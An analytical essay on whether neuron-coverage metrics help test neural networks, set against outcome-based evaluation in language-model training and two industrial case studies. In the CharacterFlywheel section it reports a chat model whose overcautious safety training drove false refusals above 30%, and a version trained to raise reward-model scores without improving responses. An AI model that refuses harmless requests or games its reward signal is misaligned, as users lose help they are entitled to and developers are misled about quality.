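In Pei and colleagues' comparison, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons, they activated 0.3%.

These percentages depend on the threshold above which a neuron counts as on, which was 0.75 after rescaling the outputs to between 0 and 1. When *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* measured a small digit classifier on its full test set, coverage was 100% at a threshold of zero and 24% at 0.75. The comparison with code coverage therefore shows that neuron coverage can be much harder to satisfy, but it does not show that satisfying it exposes more faults.

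A more direct test compared searches with and without the reward for activating new neurons. In the first of three runs on handwritten digits, the reward raised the diversity score of the failing images from 237.9 to 283.3, but the number of failing images fell from 871 to 776. In the other two runs, diversity rose by 30% and 7%, and the number of failing images again fell. Coverage rose by little more than one percentage point in each run.

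Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade, because tiny alterations to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. But their diversity score adds up the pixel differences between each generated image and its starting image, so it doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from each other or how many separate causes they reveal. In this experiment the program could only lighten or darken each image, so a higher score mostly means a bigger change in brightness.

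The retraining experiment used LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, three digit classifiers with 52 to 268 neurons. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 60,000 training images and trained for five more epochs. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than when they added random or adversarial images. The comparison is fair because each method added the same number of images.

The gain is still weak evidence for neuron coverage because there was no comparison with DeepXplore images generated without the coverage reward. The benefit may have come entirely from searching for disagreements. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret because the three networks already scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on the standard test set, which left less than two percentage points to gain there.

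Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find bad training data. They relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, then searched for images that a network trained on the clean data classified as 9 and a network trained on the altered data classified as 1. By finding the training images most similar to these, they correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method requires a network trained on clean data, which a team with bad labels won't usually have.

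### Finer measures of neuron activity

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (*DeepGauge*, 2018) objected to using one threshold for every neuron. A neuron whose output is always small may never reach 0.75, however thorough the tests. DeepXplore also rescaled outputs separately for each input, so a rescaled value of 0.3 could correspond to different original outputs for two images. Ma and colleagues instead recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and defined several criteria based mainly on that range.

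The following made-up layer shows how they work. It has three neurons, A, B and C, and each had outputs between 0 and 4 in training. A team then runs four test inputs:

| Test input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

| Criterion | Formula | Result for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above the threshold for at least one input ÷ all neurons | 3/3 at threshold 0; 2/3 at threshold 0.75 |
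| k-multisection coverage | Sections of the training range reached ÷ (k × all neurons) | 5/6 with k = 2; 5/12 with k = 4 |
| Boundary coverage | (Neurons that exceed their training maximum + neurons that fall below their minimum) ÷ (2 × all neurons) | 1/6 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that exceed their training maximum ÷ all neurons | 1/3 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one input ÷ all neurons | 2/3 with k = 1 |

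For k-multisection coverage with k = 2, the team divides each range into 0–2 and 2–4. A and C reach both halves and B reaches only the lower one, so the inputs cover five of the six sections. The third input takes A to 5, above its training range, which accounts for both the boundary and strong activation scores. A ReLU neuron cannot output a value below zero, so boundary coverage of this layer can never exceed 50%.

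Coverage for the same four inputs ranges from 17% to 100%, depending on the criterion and its settings, so a target such as "90% coverage" is meaningful only if it specifies both.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons that a test set produces across all layers. With k = 1, this single layer has two patterns, because the most active neuron is always A or C. Counting combinations partly addresses the clown problem. According to *Themis* (2024), a later method, DeepCT, also considers combinations of neurons within a layer, as k-projection coverage does.

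To test their criteria, Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. For LeNet-4, adding images from one kind of attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%, while DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed. The newer criteria are therefore more sensitive to some property of these images.

Adding the adversarial images doubled the test set from 10,000 images to 20,000, and adding images can never lower coverage. Adding 10,000 ordinary images instead would have shown how much of the rise in coverage was due to size alone. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage doesn't necessarily reveal new defects.

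### Criteria for cause and effect

Aviation guidance requires a stricter kind of coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical software. If a program acts when "a is greater than 3 or b is zero, and c is not 4", testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. Cheng and colleagues thought such rules too demanding for neural networks, but Sun, Huang and colleagues made them manageable in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by considering one pair of neurons in adjacent layers at a time.

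These coverage criteria check whether a change in an earlier neuron accompanies a change in a later one between two test inputs. A "sign" change means a neuron switches on or off. A "value" change means its output changes by an amount the developer considers significant.

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches, while the rest of its layer does not | Switches |
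| Value-sign | Changes significantly, while no neuron in its layer switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches, while the rest of its layer does not | Changes significantly without switching |
| Value-value | Changes significantly, while no neuron in its layer switches | Changes significantly without switching |

For each criterion:

coverage = neuron pairs for which some two inputs meet the condition ÷ all neuron pairs in adjacent layers

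Suppose the next layer in the example has one neuron, D, whose sum is A + C − 20B. For the first input, the sum is 5, so D is on. The fourth input differs only in that B is on, which lowers the sum to −5 and turns D off. These two inputs cover the pair B–D under the sign-sign criterion. A and C never switch, so sign-sign coverage is 1/3, although ordinary neuron coverage of the first layer was 100% at threshold zero.

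Sign-sign coverage is also much harder to achieve in real networks than neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* reports that the standard digit test set gave LeNet-1 100% neuron coverage at threshold zero but only 6% sign-sign coverage.

Sun and colleagues generated inputs specifically to meet these conditions. For one small digit classifier, they covered 99.7% of neuron pairs under the sign-sign criterion, and 18.9% of the resulting input pairs were adversarial examples. However, the program also looked for the most similar pair of images that would satisfy each condition. Sun and colleagues count similar images with different labels as adversarial examples, so the result can't be attributed to the coverage criterion alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), suggests that developers use such examples for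 retraining.

### DeepHunter and the choice of criterion

Xie and Ma, with several of the DeepGauge researchers, built DeepHunter to generate tests using the newer criteria. DeepHunter is a fuzzer, a program that makes many random alterations to inputs and keeps the promising ones. It takes a batch of correctly classified images and changes their brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates them. It limits the changes so that people should still recognise the same object. Each image can therefore keep its original label, and testing needs only one network.

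If the network gets an altered image wrong, DeepHunter saves it as a failure. It returns the remaining images to the pool for further alteration only if the batch has increased coverage. Xie and colleagues ran this process for 24 hours with each of six criteria, including a new one that counts the neurons that are among the least active in their layer. They tested the three LeNet digit classifiers and four larger networks. Adding up their results by network size gives:

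| Criterion used | Average coverage before and after | Failures, three LeNets | Failures, four larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% → 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% → 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Boundary | 0.4% → 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% → 12.3% | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k | 41.4% → 45.6% | 10,300 | 39,200 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% → 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

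Neuron coverage did about as well as the other criteria on the LeNets but far worse on the larger networks. It found no failures on ResNet-20, one of the larger networks, because after 24 batches no new image increased coverage and the program kept making single alterations to the same images. This is a good reason not to generalise from DeepXplore's retraining experiment, which used only LeNets.

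How much coverage rose was also a poor guide to the number of failures found. The k-multisection criterion had by far the largest rise but found the fewest failures on the LeNets and the second fewest overall. The failure counts also need some caution, because Pei and colleagues warned that thousands of failing images may share one cause.

DeepHunter's generated images also helped check compressed networks. When Xie and colleagues stored some or all of a network's weights with less precision, these images exposed a few new errors that the starting images had missed. A team could run the same check before releasing a compressed version of its network.

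Other coverage-guided programs soon followed. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists several, including DeepSmartFuzzer, which searches for the sequence of alterations that will increase coverage most, and TestRNN, which tests networks that process sequences. Xie and colleagues did not study whether retraining on DeepHunter's failures improved a network. Later replication work, including *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, examined retraining and found that higher coverage did not reliably produce better networks.

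## Choosing by measured outcomes instead of internal measures

Neuron coverage is a useful guide only if raising it tends to produce networks that work better. A team can check this by making the recommended change, testing the new network and comparing it with the old one. But after that comparison, the team can keep the better network, whatever its coverage. This is the main argument for deciding by outcomes. On this view, an internal measure is worth using only when it predicts results sooner or with less effort than the team could measure them.

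Developers of language models often work this way. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains and shares open models, advises developers never to change anything without testing that it helps. A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it makes the model faster, smaller or more stable without reducing performance too much. The changed model then becomes the baseline for the next test.

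The main reason for this rule is that intuition is unreliable. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text. Hugging Face suggests that the papers' academic style is too narrow.

### Trying data recipes on small models

A data recipe specifies which sources of text to use, how to filter them, how strictly to remove duplicates, and in what proportions to mix the results. The surest way to compare recipes would be to train a full-size model on each, but most teams can't afford that, so they train a small model on each recipe, rank the small models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and use the winning recipe for the large model. This works only if large models trained on the same recipes would rank in roughly the same order.

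Decision accuracy measures how often they do:

decision accuracy = pairs of options that the small and large models rank the same way ÷ all pairs

Suppose a team tests four recipes and, to check the method, also trains a large model on each:

| Recipe | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 |
| B | 39 | 55 |
| C | 38 | 50 |
| D | 35 | 47 |

Four recipes make six pairs. The small models rank A above B and the large models rank B above A, but they agree on the other five pairs. Decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The team would still have chosen A and lost three points. If the disagreement had been over C and D instead, decision accuracy would also have been 83%, but the team would have picked the best recipe. Decision accuracy therefore measures how reliable small runs are for comparisons in general, not how many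 points a wrong choice loses.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran this check on a large scale at the Allen Institute for AI. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. They ranked each recipe by the average score of its three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The repeats were necessary because chance alone could make two runs of the same recipe differ by about two percentage points.

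The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of them correctly, which leaves about 60 wrong. But these models take much less computation to train. Computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so a 150-million-parameter run needs only about 2% of the computation of a full-size run. A team could test all 25 recipes at that size with little more than half the computation of one full-size run.

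They also tried training models of several sizes on each recipe, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating to the target size. In principle, this can predict when one recipe will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size cannot. None of the eight versions they tested gave better decisions than single-size ranking for the same computation.

### Benchmarks too noisy to decide by

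The 80% figure comes from the average of ten benchmarks, and predictability varied widely between individual benchmarks. Very small models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than chance until the test models were full-size and partway through training.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, also from the Allen Institute, looked for a cheap way to recognise unreliable benchmarks in advance. They studied 30 benchmarks and defined two quantities:

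signal = (highest score − lowest score among comparable models) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints ÷ its average score

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Suppose models trained with different recipes score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and one model's score has a standard deviation of one point across its last checkpoints. If that model also averages 33%, the signal is the range divided by the average (6/33), the noise is the standard deviation divided by the average (1/33), and their ratio is 6. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise was much use alone. This makes sense because a wide spread of scores between models doesn't help if each model's score varies just as much between checkpoints.

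They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which is based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This score can improve before a model gets any question right. The table shows how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. The signal-to-noise ratios are for the larger models.

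| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.2 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 51% | 90% |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 2.5 | 59% | 88% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 80% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 9.8 | 89% | 92% |
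| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 93% |

With the usual scores, a team choosing a recipe by GSM8K or Minerva MATH at this size might as well have tossed a coin.

Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same score for small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models' answer probabilities predict large models' answer probabilities, not necessarily their accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' answer probabilities to predict large models' accuracy. The predictions were correct for about 80% of pairs on two programming benchmarks, but close to chance on two maths benchmarks. The recipe with the best bits per byte may therefore not produce a model that can solve maths problems.

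Adding questions doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more reliable. Using only 16 MMLU subjects with high signal-to-noise ratios gave decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using the full set. Bad questions may partly explain this, since half of the 20 subjects with the most known labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging scores over several checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% without extra training.

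*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a family of open language models, shows a development team using these results. The team grouped benchmarks by ability, used bits per byte to judge small models, and enlarged or dropped benchmarks that were too noisy. It also avoided running four benchmarks on its models before release, so that they could not influence its choices.

### When small runs choose the wrong recipe

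The strongest challenge to this practice concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Teams usually give every small run the same learning rate to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that the team building the large model will tune such settings to the chosen data, so this comparison may not show which dataset is best after tuning. In one of their tests, a well-known web dataset gave better results than a more strictly deduplicated version at one common learning rate, but worse results at a slightly higher one.

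They compared 23 recipes using more than 20,000 training runs and tuned the large models' settings separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the recipes' rankings on small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they reduced the small models' learning rate far enough, the correlation rose above 0.92. Their explanation is that with tiny steps, the result depends mostly on whether the training text moves the weights in a direction that also helps on the validation text. Larger steps bring in other effects that can reverse the order.

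This weakens the 80% figure from *DataDecide*, because Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and did not tune it for each recipe. But it doesn't count against choosing by outcomes, because Wang and colleagues found both the fault and the remedy by comparing small runs with the measured performance of tuned large models. Their largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so the remedy may not work for much larger ones.

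Model size can reverse a ranking too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a small dataset during training. Repeating text derived from Wikipedia 36 times gave better results than 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 was clearly better with 80 million. A larger model can probably memorise repeated text more easily, so small runs are an especially risky guide to choosing the number of repetitions.

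Other reversals hardly matter. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores for seven recipes for fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training after pretraining, on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two sizes rank 4 of the 21 pairs of recipes differently, so the decision accuracy is 81%. The recipe that scored highest on the smaller model came second on the larger one, only 0.02 points behind the best.

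### Measures that predict outcomes

Choosing by outcomes still allows the use of indirect measures that have been shown to predict those outcomes. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model too weak to solve a problem may still predict many of the expert's steps.

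Using the *DataDecide* models, one measure ranked more than 85% of recipe pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the computation needed for a full-size run. It counted how often the expert's token was among the model's five most probable ones, with more weight on common tokens. Benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well. The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the reported measure was the best of 80 for this task.

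In a second, stricter experiment, Patel and colleagues fitted combinations of the 80 measures on some benchmarks and tested them on others. The best combinations produced rankings of 18 reasoning models that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for the usual measure of how well a model predicts general web text. No single measure worked best everywhere, so a team would have to recheck its chosen measure for each new kind of decision.

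All of these measures come from a model's outputs, so the studies don't show that neuron coverage would have predicted the rankings badly. However, they provide a test that supporters of neuron coverage could run.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in a commercial product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a language model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team collected recent conversations and asked annotators which of two responses was more engaging. It used their choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses, then trained the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

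After launching each new version, the team tested it for seven days on randomly chosen users, typically 10% of traffic, and compared them with an equally large group using the current version. The two outcomes were engagement breadth, the average share of periods (such as days) in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active. The team also tracked false refusals (declining harmless requests), failures to follow a character's instructions, preachy tone, response length and emoji use, mostly by having another language model judge the responses or by applying simple rules.

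Every version was trained on newer data. The table adds the specific changes that Nie and colleagues mention.

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V2–V4 | Early training rounds | Small live trials favoured each new version, though some gains could have been chance |
| V5–V6 | Overcautious safety training | False refusals peaked at over 30% on internal conversations |
| V7 | Last version before launch | People preferred it to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 46.2% of comparisons, up from 37.4% for V3 |
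| V8 | First version after launch | Instruction failures at 5.8%, down from 26.6% in V2 |
| V9 | Images when users ask for them | Breadth +1.7% compared with text only |
| V10 | Images the model sends unprompted, and other improvements | Breadth +2.1% compared with V9 |
| V11 | Sharp rise in emoji use | Breadth +4.5%, depth +18.2% |
| V12 | Harder training towards the reward model's scores | Breadth +0.05%, depth −2.9% |
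| V13–V15 | A limit on reward-model gains, fewer emoji | Growth resumed; V14 had breadth +8.8%, depth +11.2% |

Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception, V12, is the project's strongest evidence for live comparisons. On prompts from users, the reward model scored V12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%, so V12 looked unusually good by this measure. But its win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%, and real users were less engaged. The team concluded that training had raised V12's reward model scores instead of improving its responses for people, a problem that can affect any score used as a training target. It now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

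The team assigned users at random, so the live results are strong evidence that most releases raised engagement, but they don't show which change was responsible when a release contained several. Some of the smaller improvements depend on which test is used. Instruction failures fell by 78% between V2 and V8 in one set of conversations, but by only 40% between V1 and V15 in a broader set.

Engagement is also a questionable goal. A user may spend more time with a chatbot without being better off, and a seven-day test can't show long-term effects. Meta's choice also reduced performance on other tasks. V7 scored 50.5% on a maths benchmark and 66.6% on a programming one, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. A team that decides by outcomes has to choose them well, and the method doesn't help with that.

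### Rare failures, cost and diagnosis

Average scores can miss rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures at all. A team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. But outcome tests don't have to be random. Meta's team collected cases where the model answered Hindi messages in English, and built a deliberately hard test from such failures. After retraining, the failure rate on that test fell from 75% to 1.5%.

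This reply works for failures that someone has already noticed or imagined. A chat service with millions of users will soon notice most other failures, but a maker of emergency brakes can't wait for customers to find them. A search guided by neuron activity might help here, and any failure it found would be a measured outcome. But the evidence that neuron coverage improves such searches is mixed. In Pei and colleagues' own experiment, the search found fewer images that caused failures when it was rewarded for coverage.

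Outcome testing also takes a lot of computing time or, for live trials, a large number of users. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 hours on high-end processors, but most of that went to checking the method, which other teams don't have to repeat. Small runs also take little computing time compared with training a large model on the wrong data. These points apply less to live trials. A hospital with a few hundred patients a month can't run the comparisons that Meta can, so it has to rely more on held-out data and expert review.

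The remaining objection is that a poor score reveals a problem without showing how to fix it. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Fujitsu that sorted purchase requests into categories. The company retrained it whenever monitoring detected too many mistakes, but finding the cause of a mistake was "not trivial". Retraining on similar data may not help if the cause is, for example, an ambiguous category.

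Teams can often learn more by examining failures and testing possible causes one at a time. When Meta's model began to overuse emoji, Nie and colleagues tested whether the reward model was favouring them by removing all emoji from the text it scored. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began cleaning up the training prompts as well. Activation statistics might have suggested the same cause, but the team would still have needed an experiment to confirm it.

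## Two industrial projects that followed the metrics

Two companies used activation statistics to guide their development of neural networks in 2019 and 2020, in projects supported by the EU programme FED4SAE. Ubotica Technologies, in Dublin, was building a network to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. ISSD, in Ankara, wanted one to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Researchers from fortiss, the institute that developed the eight metrics, helped both companies measure their networks and recommended next steps. Sahu and colleagues, who come from all three organisations, reported on the projects. They conclude that the metrics helped the developers make their networks more accurate and more robust, and gave them reason to trust the results, but the paper's tables support some of these claims much better than others.

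### The choice of metrics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause vision loss, which early treatment can prevent or reduce. Its signs include abnormal leaky blood vessels, pale fatty deposits and damaged nerve fibres. The fortiss press release *Medical technology* (2021) describes a plan to run Ubotica's network on a small processor inside the retinal camera, where it would make a first classification for a doctor to review. The network therefore had to be small and fast.

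The developers began with InceptionV3, an image classifier already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained only its last part on about 35,000 public retinal photographs. The features in its last hidden layer still came from everyday pictures, so measuring them would have revealed little about what the network had learned from retinas. The team therefore changed the design before any metric had produced a useful result, adding two layers, of 1,024 and 512 neurons, and training the whole network.

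ISSD started from YOLOv3, a standard network that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. The two teams went through the phases of development with fortiss and made similar choices:

| Metric or tool | Retina | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Dropped, because the images had few labels | Dropped, because conditions in a tunnel hardly vary |
| Formal verification | Dropped, because the team didn't understand the features well enough to write rules | Dropped for the same reason, and because the network was a standard one |
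| Histogram of active neurons | Used | Used |
| Neuron k-projection coverage | Used | Used |
| Perturbation loss | Used | Used |
| Runtime monitor | Used | Dropped, because human operators check the alarms |

Some of these reasons are weak. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, trained InceptionV3 networks on retinal images from the same public source as Ubotica's. On held-out images from that source, their system correctly classified 90.6% of diseased cases and 84.7% of the others. On a second public collection, the figures fell to 81.8% and 71.2%. One suggested explanation was that the networks had adapted to the cameras and patients in the first collection. Scenario coverage could have revealed such a gap if Ubotica had had labels for camera type and patient group, so the lack of labels was a reason to collect some.

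ISSD's reason for leaving out the monitor is also odd. Sahu and colleagues explain that tunnels need automatic detection because operators who watch many screens lose concentration. An operator can reject a false alarm, but is much less likely to notice an event the system misses.

### Coverage of the retinal network during training

The fortiss researchers measured pair coverage (neuron k-projection coverage with k = 2) in the new 512-neuron layer at six points during training, separately for diseased and healthy eyes. A layer of this size has 523,264 cells to fill.

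The table also shows how many neurons were on for some images and off for others, calculated from the paper's figures for single neurons. Each of the 512 neurons fills one of its two cells, or both if it switched, so the number that switched is the number of filled cells minus 512.

| Epoch | Pair coverage, diseased | Pair coverage, healthy | Neurons that switched, diseased | Neurons that switched, healthy |
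|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1% | 36.4% | 113 | 115 |
| 20 | 64.4% | 58.8% | 344 | 315 |
| 40 | 55.2% | 53.8% | 275 | 269 |
| 60 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 223 | 206 |
| 80 | 34.6% | 33.2% | 95 | 82 |
| 110 | 33.8% | 34.9% | 88 | 98 |

The paper misprints the last coverage figure for diseased eyes as 59.6%, although its count of 176,847 filled cells gives 33.8%. The misprint would make coverage seem to rebound at the end of training. The paper also prints single-neuron coverage for healthy eyes at epoch 60 as 76.1%, when the count gives 70.1%.

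Even 33.8% makes the activity look more varied than it was, because a single image puts every pair of neurons into one of its four combinations and so gives 25% coverage. By epoch 110, only 88 of the 512 neurons ever switched for diseased eyes, which limits pair coverage to 34.3%. Counting the neurons that switched would have given the developers nearly the same information as counting pairs.

Sahu and colleagues attribute the early rise to the network learning features of retinas, and the later fall to it losing features of everyday objects. That may be right, but the 512-neuron layer was new and had never been trained on everyday objects, so any such features must have come from earlier layers. Neurons can also stop responding because training has pushed their sums below zero for every image, whether or not their features were useful. Sahu and colleagues don't report accuracy for the earlier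 checkpoints, so readers can't tell whether the network improved as coverage fell.

The histograms were more encouraging. In the initial network, a typical image of either class activated about 2,000 of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer. As the new network trained, healthy eyes activated fewer neurons and diseased eyes more. Sahu and colleagues considered this pattern more trustworthy because recognising a disease, unlike recognising its absence, should depend on finding features. The pattern is reassuring but weak evidence about individual diagnoses, since the finished network still classified 37% of diseased eyes as healthy.

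### Accuracy after pruning

The developers took low coverage to mean that a smaller set of neurons would probably give the same classifications, so they decided to prune. They chose channels from across the network based on how often each was zero, rather than on the coverage figures, which described a single layer.

The last column below is the plain average of the two class accuracies, which gives diseased and healthy eyes equal weight.

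| Share pruned | Diseased eyes correct | Healthy eyes correct | Overall accuracy | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| 22% | 60.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| 38% | 64.0% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 71.8% |
| 56% | 57.9% | 84.4% | 77.5% | 71.2% |
| 74% | 59.1% | 83.2% | 76.9% | 71.2% |

At 74% pruning, the network took less than half as long to make a prediction, and overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. This speedup is the best-supported benefit in the retinal project. In its press release, fortiss credits the coverage metric with the reduction in size and calls the effect on accuracy insignificant.

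Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since the unpruned network was only 3.5 points better than always answering "healthy" (about 73.5%). Accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%. The test images used for the runtime monitor included 915 diseased eyes, and a fall of this size would mean about 36 more missed cases in that set. Some of this could be chance, and the network with 38% pruning found slightly more diseased eyes than the original, though it also raised more false alarms. But the average of the accuracies on the two classes never rises as pruning increases, which suggests a small real loss that overall accuracy doesn't show.

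The 0.1-point fall is doubtful. For the four pruned networks, the overall accuracy matches the figure calculated from the class accuracies, assuming a test set with the monitor's mix of diseased and healthy eyes. For the unpruned network, the same calculation gives about 77.7% instead of the reported 77.0%, and the monitor's results give 77.5%. The true loss was therefore probably between 0.6 and 0.9 points, which is still small.

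A known risk of pruning is that most of the accuracy loss falls on the weaker class. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) describes how pruned networks tend to improve on classes they already handled well and get worse on those they handled badly. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that rare conditions are especially vulnerable in medical imaging, and warns that a pruned network may keep an acceptable overall score while relying on different parts of the image. A team that prunes a diagnostic network should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each class before it starts.

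The pruned networks also had the advantage of extra training. If the 74% refers to channels, reaching it in 2% cuts took at least 37 rounds of retraining, or 370 more epochs, whereas the unpruned network trained for only 110 epochs in total. The same extra training might have improved the unpruned network or made it overfit. Without that test, the table shows only the combined effect of pruning and retraining.

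The paper gives no accuracy for the initial InceptionV3 model, so these figures do not show whether the metrics improved the retinal network's accuracy. The final accuracy was not high by the standards of the field. Voets and colleagues did far better on diseased eyes with similar images, although they combined ten networks and looked only for moderate or worse disease, which is easier to see than the mild cases in Ubotica's diseased class. In England, human graders must identify more than 85% of patients who need referral and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits and found that they identified between 83.7% and 98.7% of patients who needed referral. This task was also easier than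 Ubotica's, but a system that misses 37% to 41% of diseased eyes would need much more work before it could screen patients.

### Noise in the retinal images

The team added six kinds of disturbance to the retinal images: Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel), salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots), Poisson noise, blur, and changes in brightness and gain. The first two did the most damage, but to opposite classes:

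| Noise | Average loss of confidence, diseased eyes | Average loss of confidence, healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about 50% | 10% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 5% | about 80% |

The network was about 90% confident in its correct "healthy" answers, so an 80% loss of confidence would usually make it classify a healthy eye as diseased. A noisy sensor could therefore cause many false referrals, a risk that a single average for both classes would have hidden.

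The developers guessed that Gaussian noise stops the network from detecting lesions by blurring their edges, and that the network misclassifies salt-and-pepper dots as small lesions. Sahu and colleagues take the small losses in the other class as support for this explanation. But the same results would appear if each kind of noise biased the network towards one answer on every image, for reasons unrelated to lesions. The developers could have tested their explanation by adding noise only to the lesions, or only to the areas around them.

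The metric revealed a weakness in the retinal network, but the paper does not report retraining the network on noisy images or measuring it a second time. This part of the project therefore provides no evidence that the network became more robust.

### Errors the runtime monitor missed

Ubotica's runtime monitor used the 512-neuron layer and gave a warning unless it found an exact match in the training data. Sahu and colleagues report the results for 3,483 images, of which the network classified 784 wrongly. Regrouping their figures shows how the errors relate to the warnings:

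| Matching patterns in the training data | Images | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the class the network predicted | 3,334 | 720 | 22% |
| In both classes | 122 | 55 | 45% |
| None, so the monitor warns | 27 | 9 | 33% |

The monitor flagged 27 images, fewer than 1% of the total, and those included 9 of the 784 errors. A random sample of 27 images would have contained about six. Sahu and colleagues point out that the network's average confidence on these unfamiliar images was at least 92%, and they conclude that confidence is a poor guide to unknown cases. This conclusion is reasonable, since only 18 of the 27 answers were correct. But the monitor was not a much better guide, because it gave no warning for the other 775 errors.

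The software was already at its strictest setting. It can also accept patterns that differ in a few neurons, but this would produce even fewer warnings. Warnings were probably so rare because the layer's coverage was low. When only about a hundred neurons ever switch, a new image is likely to repeat a pattern from the training data, even if the network gets that image wrong.

Patterns that occurred in both classes were a better sign of error, since nearly half of the images with these patterns were misclassified. But the network's average confidence in these images was only 51% to 53%, so an ordinary check for low confidence would probably have found many of them without a record of activations.

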